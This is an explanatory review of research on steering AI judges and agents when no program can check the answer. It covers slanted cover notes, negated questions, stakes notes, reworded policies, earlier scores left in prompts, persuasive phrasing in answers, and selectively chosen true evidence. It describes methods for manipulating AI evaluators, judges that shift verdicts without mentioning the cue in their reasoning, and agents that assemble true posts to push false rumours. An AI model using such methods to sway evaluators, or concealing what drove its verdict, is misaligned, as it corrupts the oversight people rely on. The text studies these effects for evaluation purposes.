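# Can framing and selective emphasis steer AI judges and agents when no program can check the answer?

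## What does it mean to steer an AI judge when nothing can check the answer?

A company asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to approve or reject a plan for securing its network. An earlier audit listed 20 weaknesses, and the plan repairs 17 of them. One cover note introduces it as a plan that "closes most known gaps", and another as a plan that "leaves some gaps open". Both notes are true, and the plan is the same in both cases. If the model approves the plan with the first note and rejects it with the second, the difference in wording changed the decision.

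An AI judge is a language model that someone asks to score, compare, approve or reject something. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a function that takes the item, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as searching, running code or buying things. An agent can also serve as a judge, opening files and inspecting the work before it decides. A deterministic checker is a program, such as a unit test, a solver or a proof checker, that returns the same correct verdict whatever anyone says about the work. The security plan has no such checker, because no program can determine whether this company can tolerate three open weaknesses.

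Organisations already give models questions of this sort. The American arbitration body AAA-ICDR (2025) offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system extracts the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*), and a human arbitrator must authorise the outcome. The system had issued no award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's bulletin *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). In scientific publishing, the 2026 AAAI conference, a large meeting on AI research, added an AI reviewer to the panel for its submissions, "with mixed results" (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*).

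### Who holds the answer

What an experiment on steering can prove depends on who knows the right verdict.

Sometimes a program can check the answer, and someone runs it. A function that should sort a list either passes its tests or fails them, whatever a cover note says about it. Such tasks give firm evidence about the work but little about steering, since nobody needs the judge's opinion. The program also checks only what its programmers wrote it to check, so a sorting test doesn't show whether the code is safe to deploy.

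Most experiments use sealed-answer tasks, in which the researcher has the answer and the judge does not. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated requirements. In half of the cases, the recommended restaurant broke exactly one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed this. With such an answer key, a researcher can separately count how often the judge accepts flawed work and how often it rejects sound work. The key itself may be wrong, however. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took part of theirs from public collections of preferred and rejected answers, and they concede that some of the rejected ones may be just as good. They also warn that their results may not carry over to judgments with no reference answer,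 such as whether an explanation helps a lay reader, where tone and style may matter more.

On an open task, nobody has an answer to check the judge against. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) collects examples: platforms that ask models to identify "hate speech", employers who ask which applicants are "qualified", and an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts". On such tasks an experiment can show only that a judge contradicts itself, and how much that proves depends on the question. Whether a plan will withstand next year's attacks has a true answer that nobody knows yet, so if a judge makes two opposite forecasts about the same plan, one must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. When the question turns on a contested term, both verdicts may be defensible, and the contradiction then shows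 that a change in wording decided something people would otherwise have debated.

Sealed-answer and open tasks are both unverifiable, because the judge has no checker when it decides. Conclusions about open tasks have to be inferred largely from evidence on sealed-answer tasks, and that inference is a weak point in the whole subject.

### Framing, selective emphasis and doubt-casting

Framing means changing how something is presented without changing the thing itself. The two cover notes are an example only if the judge also has the plan. A judge that sees only the notes gets different information from each, because a plan that repairs 5 of 20 weaknesses fits "leaves some gaps open" but not "closes most known gaps".

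Selective emphasis means steering a judge by choosing which true statements to show or stress. For example, a summary can describe the 17 repairs at length and omit the three remaining holes without containing a false sentence. Doubt-casting means questioning a verdict, an option or a source without new evidence, as when someone responds to an approval with only "are you sure about that?" These categories overlap, and the gloomy cover note arguably does a little of each.

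Slanting a true description is different from lying. If a note falsely claims that the plan closes all 20 gaps, a judge can catch the error by comparing the note with the plan, but an accurate note has no such error to find. Slanting is also different from what security researchers call prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in the document telling the model to approve it. That attack depends on the model treating the material under review as a command, so the natural defence is to keep commands and material separate. Separating them doesn't protect against a description that is accurate but slanted.

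Experiments do not always separate framing from falsehood. The cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested include a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse of two answers, and an invented citation. Both fit the definition of framing because they leave the substance of the answers unchanged, but both are also untrue. Such tests are better evidence of what a dishonest author could achieve than of what an honest author with a slant could.

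### Counting flips

Researchers can measure steering without an answer key by holding the content fixed, varying the presentation and counting how often the verdict changes. *Framing Matters* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of cases in which the verdict under the new framing differs from the verdict under the original one. Each judge is compared with itself because, as *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) explains, judges lean in different directions even on clean text, so one judge's verdicts make a poor standard for another's. The flip rate measures how stable a judge's verdicts are, but not whether they are correct.

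An AI judge's verdict can change even when the prompt stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent each prompt ten times to four judges from 2025 and 2026. The temperature was set to zero, at which a model should always pick its likeliest next word and so give the same answer every time. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the items where Gemini's verdict varied at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The noise is concentrated in close calls, where one would also expect framing to affect the verdict.

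A raw flip rate of 8% could therefore mean a strong framing effect in one judge and none in another. To correct for this, Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change under the cue. They call the remainder the excess. The correction matters for current models, since GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts on everyday questions and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 90.7%. It can also reverse comparisons between language models and the typed decision models in the same study, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and hardly ever change a verdict by chance. The typical decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by raw flips, but was steadier in only three by excess.

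The excess understates the cue's effect, because a chance flip can undo a flip that the cue caused. Suppose a judge with two possible verdicts flips 10% of them at random and 20% because of the cue. If the two causes are independent, 26% of verdicts change (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10). Subtracting the 10% chance rate leaves an excess of 16 percentage points, compared with the cue's true effect of 20.

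For some judges the baseline is zero. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models on 100 pairs of answers. Each model repeated all of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, but changed between 19 and 47 of them when the two answers in each pair swapped places.

Besides repetition, it is worth controlling for the change in wording itself, since any added sentence may change a judge's verdict, whatever it says. *Framing Matters* keeps a separate count for plain paraphrase, and Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral note that described one of the AI assistants being compared as a "software engineer". For the decision models, notes that gave the assistant an identity such as "refugee" changed no more verdicts than the neutral note did, so without that control the changes would have looked like prejudice.

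A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is good either, because a judge that approves everything never flips. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits reworded a claim without changing its reach, and others were small changes that human annotators agreed did change it. With the judges set to comparable steadiness, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered a claim's reach. A remedy could lower the flip rate by making a judge less attentive, and measuring flips alone would not reveal this.

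### Readier to reject, or worse at telling

Flips also don't show what kind of change took place. Suppose, using invented numbers, a judge reviews 100 flawed plans and 100 sound ones under a neutral note, then reviews them again under one of two other notes.

| Presentation | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Discrimination | Verdicts changed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 70 | 10 | 60 points | – |
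| Alarming note | 90 | 30 | 60 points | 40 |
| Confusing note | 50 | 30 | 20 points | 40 |

Discrimination is how well the judge tells flawed from sound work, measured as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Under the alarming note, the judge rejects 20 more flawed plans and 20 more sound ones. This is a threshold shift, because the judge is more willing to call a plan flawed but no worse at telling the two kinds apart. Accuracy stays at 80%. The confusing note causes just as many flips and leaves total rejections at 80, the same as under the neutral note, but discrimination falls sharply and accuracy drops to 60%. (The last column assumes that all flips within each group go in the same direction.) A shifted threshold can be reset, but a judge that has lost its discrimination needs better evidence or a better model.

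Many studies use a finer measure from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with observers looking for faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the formulas. With H for the detection rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a rate into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ measures how well the judge distinguishes flawed items from sound ones, and c, the criterion, is its threshold for calling an item "flawed". A lower c means the judge says "flawed" more readily. The neutral and alarming notes both give a d′ of 1.81, but c falls from 0.38 with the neutral note to −0.38 with the alarming one. The confusing note lowers d′ to 0.52.

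The restaurant experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues shows a threshold shift in real models and a difficulty in measuring it. The researchers attached to each recommendation an increasingly elaborate account of how carefully an assistant had checked it. When the customer reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, average false alarms across the five models rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while detection stayed between 99% and 100%. Discrimination, measured as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, fell from 60 points to 40. Measured as d′, it held, at 2.42 before and 2.68 after, because the step from 99% to nearly 100% detection is large on the bell curve that d′ uses. That step rests on about four missed flaws out of 285, so the slight rise in d′ deserves little weight. The data support the conclusion that the models kept catching the planted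 errors and became much more likely to reject good work. The size of this change varied widely, with false alarms rising from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next 80B and from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When a changed verdict is right

A flip is an error only if the new words gave the judge no information that it lacked, and often they do give some. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to label texts and told them in advance what share should be labeled "AI". Raising that share from 20% to 80% moves the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so a rational judge should multiply its odds of "AI" for every text by sixteen. Base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, moved too little, covering between 6% and 51% of that shift on a logarithmic scale.

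Testimony works in a similar way. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI agents judged records of other agents' work. Telling them that the work had a certain kind of fault swayed them far more than asking them to look for one. A remark credited to a domain expert also swayed them more than one credited to an earlier AI judge. A sensible human reviewer would respond to these differences in the same way. This is arguably still a weakness, because the judges could inspect the record themselves and yet abandoned correct verdicts.

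Agents that analyse data are a harder case. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers under different descriptions, drawn from medicine, elections and geopolitics, and found that their conclusions leaned towards what the models already believed about each topic. This is framing in a wider sense, because the description changes what the numbers are about. Someone with good prior reasons to expect a drug to work can reasonably read a weak result more favourably than someone with none. Those reasons don't justify searching harder for evidence on the favoured side, but the study reports only suggestive evidence that the agents did this.

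Even a cue that looks worthless can be informative. The decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to choose an answer less often when it carried an invented citation. That is a bias if a citation should make no difference. But some of the citations were implausible, and a bogus reference is a fair reason to distrust an answer. Only a test with real citations could show whether the models were biased against citations or reasonably distrusted fake ones.

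## Do verdicts change when only the wording around the judged work changes?

Most yes-or-no questions can be put to an AI judge in two opposite forms. A judge that answers "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic should answer "no" when asked whether it is non-toxic. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges with both forms. The judges assessed whether answers were truthful, whether comments were toxic and whether sentences were grammatical, with 1,000 items for each task. They also assessed whether 300 responses to forbidden requests gave usable help, a task known as jailbreak detection. The prompts told the judges to think step by step before answering.

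A judge contradicts itself when it says "yes" to both forms or "no" to both. With YY for the share of items that get two yeses and NN for the share that get two noes:

inconsistency = YY + NN  and  leaning = ½ (YY − NN)

Inconsistency, the flip rate for this design, is how often the judge gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, when the answers should be opposite. The leaning, which Hwang and colleagues call acquiescence bias, is the judge's share of "yes" answers minus 50%, so it is positive if the judge tends to agree with what the question asserts. A judge that answers by coin toss has an inconsistency of 50% and no leaning, while one that always says "yes" has an inconsistency of 100% and a leaning of +50 points.

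Averaged over the four tasks, inconsistency ranged from 66.3% for LLaMA 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, to 5.7% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 had a rate of 5.8%, and the largest open models were close behind, with 7.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 7.9% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Larger models were generally more consistent, but there were exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B was inconsistent on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with only 5.7% for the smaller 7B version.

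Hwang and colleagues repeated identical prompts for only one judge, GPT-5-mini. Its verdicts differed across three runs on 0.8% of items, so chance explains little of the 5.7% that changed when the wording did. The other 13 judges have no such baseline. Chance could hardly explain the highest rate, 66%, but it might explain a good part of GPT-5's 5.8%, since some of the judges that Ayyagari tested changed their verdicts about as often when the prompt stayed the same.

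The direction of the contradictions differed by developer. LLaMA models leaned towards agreement, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and OpenAI's models towards rejection, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Qwen models went both ways, and the 3B version leaned 18 points towards "no". The published figures imply that GPT-5 answered "no" to both forms of the question on about 3.7% of items and "yes" to both on about 1%, while LLaMA 3.3 70B answered "yes" to both on about 6.6% and "no" to both on about 1.8%. Whoever writes the question therefore shifts the judge's threshold, probably unknowingly, by choosing the positive or negative form. Switching from the positive to the negative form would make GPT-5 attribute the property to about 2.8 percentage points more of the items, and LLaMA 3.3 70B to about 4.8 points fewer.

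### Framing or trouble with negation?

These contradictions could come from framing, or the judges could be misreading "non-" and "not". Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested negation, not the classic framing effect, in which describing the same outcome as a gain rather than a loss changes people's choices.

The leanings help separate the two explanations. A judge that overlooks the negation says "yes" twice to toxic comments and "no" twice to harmless ones, so on a balanced collection its contradictions should split about evenly. LLaMA 3.2 1B fits this pattern, since it contradicted itself more often than random guessing would and had almost no leaning. For GPT-5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B, about four in five contradictions run the same way. That looks more like a default answer for close calls, with the judge tending to say "yes" or "no" whichever claim the question makes. In one case,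 GPT-5 denied that a response about stealing from a charity gave usable guidance, saying it was vague. Asked the reverse, it denied that the response *avoided* giving usable guidance, saying it described a specific tactic.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates the effect of naming an answer from the effect of negation, although it tested question answering rather than judging. Nine open models were given cases from law, finance and medicine, with questions that varied separately in which answer they named ("is this a consumer question?") and whether they contained a negation. The multiple-choice questions contained no negation, and naming an option still changed the answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 84% of the time when the question named the right option and 34% when it named a wrong one. The gap was much smaller for the 70B version, at 67% against 61%.

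Negation seems to add difficulty of its own. On the yes-or-no questions, half of them negated, no model answered every version of even one case correctly. On the multiple-choice questions, models did so for between 1% and 35% of cases. Part of that difference arises because each case had about twice as many yes-or-no versions to get right. The models also had to answer immediately, without the written reasoning that Hwang and colleagues asked for. Both causes probably contribute, with misread negation mattering most in small models and the named option still having some influence on larger ones.

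### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked judges the same question each time but changed what they told them about the consequences of the answer. The 1,520 responses, collected before any judging began, were safe answers, subtly harmful answers, overtly harmful answers and refusals. Three judges labeled each response safe or unsafe, first with a neutral instruction and then with a note about the stakes. In one version of the note, models with low scores would be retrained. In another, they would be shut down permanently. In a third, models with high scores would reach millions of users.

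The notes mostly made the judges more lenient. The largest shift on the two safety collections came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For one set of requests, it flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses under the bland instruction and 23.3% after the note about millions of users. The researchers had expected that note to make judges stricter, since a mistake would do more damage.

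The average effect is smaller than the study's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues report mean shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points towards "safe" across the two safety collections. Their detailed tables give a mean of about 1.6 points overall, with about 2.7 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and only about 0.5 on WildGuard, a set of adversarial prompts from real use. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, note, collection and response type, became stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. On a third collection, of ordinary questions, the judges became harsher on refusals. DeepSeek-V3 called 55% of refusals unsafe without a note and 66% with the note threatening shutdown.

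Where the judges did become more lenient, they mostly raised their threshold for flagging any response. With the retraining note, Qwen2.5-72B flagged fewer of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses (32.7%, down from 38.7%) but also fewer of the safe ones (7.3%, down from 10.0%). The gap between the two rates shrank by only about three points.

It is less clear that the stakes themselves caused the shift. The researchers did not measure how much verdicts vary when the same prompt is run again, and the DeepSeek-R1 judge ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes its verdicts partly random. They also did not test a neutral note of the same length. Each note was two sentences under the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", so perhaps any official-sounding preamble would have had a similar effect. That would explain why good and bad consequences pushed the judges in the same direction.

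Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning for any mention of the note. They report none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But the search keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and one would expect a few of these to appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content. Because the count was zero, it should be checked that the search was run on the reasoning text.

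The conclusion has some independent support. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached dates to competing answers and found that judges favoured the answer with the more recent date, usually without mentioning the date in their explanations. Two judges that did mention it still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points when the paper swapped the dates. A cue can therefore sway a judge whether or not the judge mentions it.

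### Rewriting the rules

A judge's instructions often contain a written policy as well as a question. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy. Some versions restructured its sentences, swapped in synonyms or moved its exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. All three annotators had to agree that these versions preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold.

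Other versions did change the meaning. One softened "must not" to "should avoid", and another replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The researchers ran each original prompt three times. In the table below, the three middle columns show how far the flips exceeded the disagreement among those runs, and the last column shows all flips.

| Judge | Disagreement on reruns | Sentences restructured | Exceptions moved | "Must not" softened | Strict policy made lenient |
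|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Their figures don't support this for the large change, which made the policy lenient. That change flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so the judges were evidently responding to what the policy said.

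The claim is better supported for the small change. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changes what the policy requires, yet it moved verdicts no more than harmless rewording did. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows this most clearly, with no excess flips when the rule was weakened and 9.1% when its exceptions were moved. An organisation that slightly changes its policy can't assume that the judge's verdicts will reflect the change, or that tidying the text will leave them unchanged.

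GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale model in the test, changed its verdicts just as often when the policy was left alone as when it was harmlessly reworded. Weng and colleagues still count 31% of its flips as unreasonable, because they occurred on clear cases after a rewrite that preserved the meaning, but those flips are better read as ordinary noise. The newer and larger judge was steadier on this test, though one model is weak evidence about frontier models in general.

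How steady the judges were also depended on the policy. When the researchers repeated the test with a second policy, excess flips after harmless rewording ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the steadiest of the four smaller judges to the least steady. A judge that passes the test with one organisation's policy therefore needs retesting with another's.

Adding administrative clutter (version numbers and notes about a review committee) to the policy also flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini, whose noise alone was 6.8%, so the clutter probably caused less than half of those flips.

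Two other parts of the prompt, the judge's instructions and the worked examples that often accompany them, have been tested less thoroughly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared an instruction that began "You are an impartial judge" with one that asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator", and found that the majority verdict over 20 runs changed on several of ten questions. Only the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than phrasing. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested the effect of worked examples on a judge of answers to questions about videos. The judge accepted more answers when most of the examples ended in acceptance, but it didn't accept fewer when an equally large majority ended in rejection.

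### Leaving an earlier score in view

Some systems send work back for revision until a judge accepts it, and the previous score may stay in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how such a score affects the judge. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 required for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from the failing range, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

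Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores dropped by 0.41 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores hardly changed (0.03), and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect, so model size did not predict which judges were affected. The effect was weakest for code review and several times larger for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. The researchers called each judge 100 times for every combination of text, condition and temperature setting, so chance variation between runs can't explain these averages.

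In psychology, "anchoring" means that an estimate drifts towards a number the person has just seen. It is doubtful that this happened here. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when an earlier score appeared. It made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the judge seems to have marked the text down because someone had failed it before. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score did follow the earlier one, rising by about 0.27 for every extra point.

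A judge can reasonably mark down a text that an earlier reviewer failed, and here the prompt presented the score as genuine, with no sign that it was random. To test whether such labels do harm, Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance classes. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label.

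The classifier had labeled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers attached wrong labels to these, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, even though it could read the messages itself. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without help, it switched to the attached wrong label on 17. The test supplied only wrong labels, so it doesn't show how much correct ones would help. In a working system, labels from a reasonably accurate first reviewer could raise or lower overall accuracy.

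### Wording inside the work

The author of a piece of work also controls its wording. Mathematics is a good place to test whether wording alone changes a verdict, because a wrong solution stays wrong however it is presented. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), an earlier paper from largely the same team as Hwang and colleagues, added seven kinds of persuasive language to otherwise unchanged answers. Every judge in the study was vulnerable. The judges often gave flawed solutions higher scores when the phrases were present, and combining several kinds increased the effect. When a judge compared two solutions side by side, the phrases could reverse a ranking that it had first got right. None of these phrases bears on whether the mathematics is correct, so it is hard to defend a changed verdict here as a reasonable response to new information.

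Tone can affect a judge's verdict even when the answer doesn't try to persuade. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, wrote assertive and hedged answers to 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The hedged versions added phrases such as "I think" or "probably". The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the reference answer and could declare a tie. When both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and declared a tie in the other four.

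Yet the same judge showed no bias when it assessed answers one at a time, accepting 99.8% of the correct assertive answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. In paired comparisons, assertiveness decided the outcome almost only when the two answers did not differ in correctness. When a hedged correct answer was paired with an assertive wrong one, the judge picked the wrong answer in 2 of 1,280 pairs.

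When both answers in a pair were wrong, GPT-4o-mini usually declared a tie, but where it did choose, it picked the assertive answer 116 times and the hedged one 30 times. Preferring the assertive answer is easy to defend when both are right, since being right and sure is arguably better than being right and unsure. By the same reasoning, a hedged wrong answer should beat a confident wrong one. The result therefore suggests that the judge favored confident wording rather than justified confidence.

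It is unclear how far this result applies to unverifiable tasks. The judge in this experiment had the correct answer, so tone could do very little harm. A judge comparing two security plans has no correct answer to consult and will often find the plans about equally good, so a sensitivity to tone that matters only in ties could decide many cases. Nobody has shown this directly, and the study covers only one older model and one-sentence answers.

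Datta and Baitalik also show how easily such an experiment can mislead. In their pilot of 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones, which looked like a heavy penalty for hedging. Much of the gap came from awkward Hindi sentences that the judge could plausibly misread. After the researchers rewrote the templates, the penalty disappeared for answers judged singly and remained only when the judge compared answers in pairs.

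The effects in the following table are measured in different ways, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a stronger influence.

| Study | Models | What varied | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 14 judges, from LLaMA 3.2 1B to GPT-5 | A question and its negation | Contradictory answers on 5.7% to 66.3% of items |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine open models answering questions | Which option the question names | Accuracy of 84% or 34% for Llama 3.1 8B, 67% or 61% for the 70B version |
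| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1 32B, DeepSeek-V3 | A note on what the verdict will lead to | About 1.6 points fewer "unsafe" verdicts on average, 9.8 at most on the safety collections |
| *The Judge Who Never Admits* | Two judges that mentioned the dates | Date labels on competing answers | Choices shifted by 37 and 32 points |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol | Policy wording, with the meaning preserved | 1.1% to 7.6% excess flips over all rewrites for the four smaller judges, none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
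| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Eight judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | An earlier failing score left in the prompt | Scores lower by 0.01 to 0.71 on a five-point scale |
| *Can You Trick the Grader?* | Every judge in the study | Persuasive phrases in the answer | Higher scores for flawed solutions, some correct rankings reversed |
| Datta and Baitalik | GPT-4o-mini | Assertive or hedged tone in equally correct answers | Assertive answer chosen in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs, no gap when judged singly |

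## Can true statements, selectively chosen, mislead AI systems?

A judge that has the whole security plan can check a slanted cover note against it. Selection removes that safeguard, because the judge never sees what someone left out. Suppose the company has run ten tests on the plan, such as staged break-ins, and the plan's author sends the judge three of the results, all genuine and favourable. How much should these results raise the judge's confidence in the plan?

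Whether true statements mislead a judge depends on how the author chose them. Suppose the judge initially considers a good plan and a bad one equally likely, and each test independently comes out favourable with probability 0.7 for a good plan and 0.4 for a bad one. If the author picks three results at random and all are favourable, each multiplies the odds that the plan is good by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The odds rise from 1 to 1.75³, about 5.4, so the judge should be 84% confident that the plan is good.

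If the author sent the best three of the ten, the judge has learned only that at least three tests went well. That happens 99.8% of the time with a good plan and 83.3% of the time with a bad one. The odds therefore rise to just 0.998/0.833, about 1.2, and the judge should be 55% confident. The more tests the author had to choose from, the less the best three are worth:

| Tests run | Chance of three or more favourable results, good plan | Same chance, bad plan | Justified confidence after seeing the best three |
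|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 6.4% | 84% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83.3% | 55% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 50% |

These figures apply only if the author had room for just three results. If the author could have sent all ten, the seven missing results are evidence too. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that a sceptical audience can force an interested party to reveal everything, if the audience knows what that party could have proved. An author with ten favourable results would show all ten. An author with nine would then show nine, because hiding any would make the plan look worse, and the same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on. A judge who follows this argument assumes that the seven missing results were bad. Each bad result halves the odds (0.3/0.6), so the judge's confidence falls to 4%.

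The same three true results can thus justify a confidence of 84%, 55% or 4%, and the judge can't tell from the results alone which figure applies. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) notes that when evidence can be verified, an interested party can't lie but can usually still leave things out. Audiences may also correct too little for these omissions. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites support for the view that audiences are sceptical of selected evidence, but not sceptical enough.

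A persuader who chooses what evidence to gather can steer even a judge who fully accounts for that choice. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow considered a persuader who hides nothing but chooses which investigation to run. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it incriminates. The judge knows how the investigation works and correctly infers the probability of guilt from each result, yet convicts twice as many people as are guilty. An author who decides which tests to run on a security plan has similar power, even if the judge sees every result.

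### Do language models discount selected evidence?

A direct test would give a model the ten-test example, change only the account of how the author chose the three results, and check whether the model's confidence moves between 84%, 55% and 4%. Experiments on related questions suggest that models would make this correction unevenly. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied how informative and reliable the evidence was. Models became more confident when given true supporting evidence, as they should, but departed from Bayesian reasoning with other kinds of evidence.

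*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models discount a report they can't verify. The model had to work out which of two urns someone was drawing coloured chips from. It saw one chip, and another participant then reported the colour of a second. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model didn't know that and had to estimate the participant's reliability. An estimate of 50% makes a report worthless to the model, because the report is then as likely to be false as true.

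Across 6,600 sessions with ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, how much the models discounted a report depended heavily on who made it. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black and in 9% when it described the participant as white, although the evidence was the same. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they discarded a report.

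A judge has to adjust more finely for selective sources than for unreliable ones. It has to accept each statement as true but give the whole set less weight, and how much less depends on results it can't see. Feedback helped in the urn game. When Arnold and colleagues told models after every round whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between Black and white participants fell below 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four of five configurations. A judge on an unverifiable task gets no such feedback when it decides.

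### True posts and false rumours

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to lead models to false conclusions using only true material. They took a public collection of Twitter posts about nine news events, with rumours labelled by whether they had turned out to be true, and kept the six events with enough data, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. For evidence they used the 4,950 posts on these events labelled as true or as ordinary news, and for targets they used 1,090 rumours labelled false or unverified.

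For each target, a team of AI agents selected true material, arranged it to suggest the rumour, and posted it across several accounts. Five copies of the model under test then read the feed independently, each acting as a neutral analyst. An analyst could endorse the rumour, endorse the true account or say it was uncertain. Only endorsing the rumour counted as a success for the agents.

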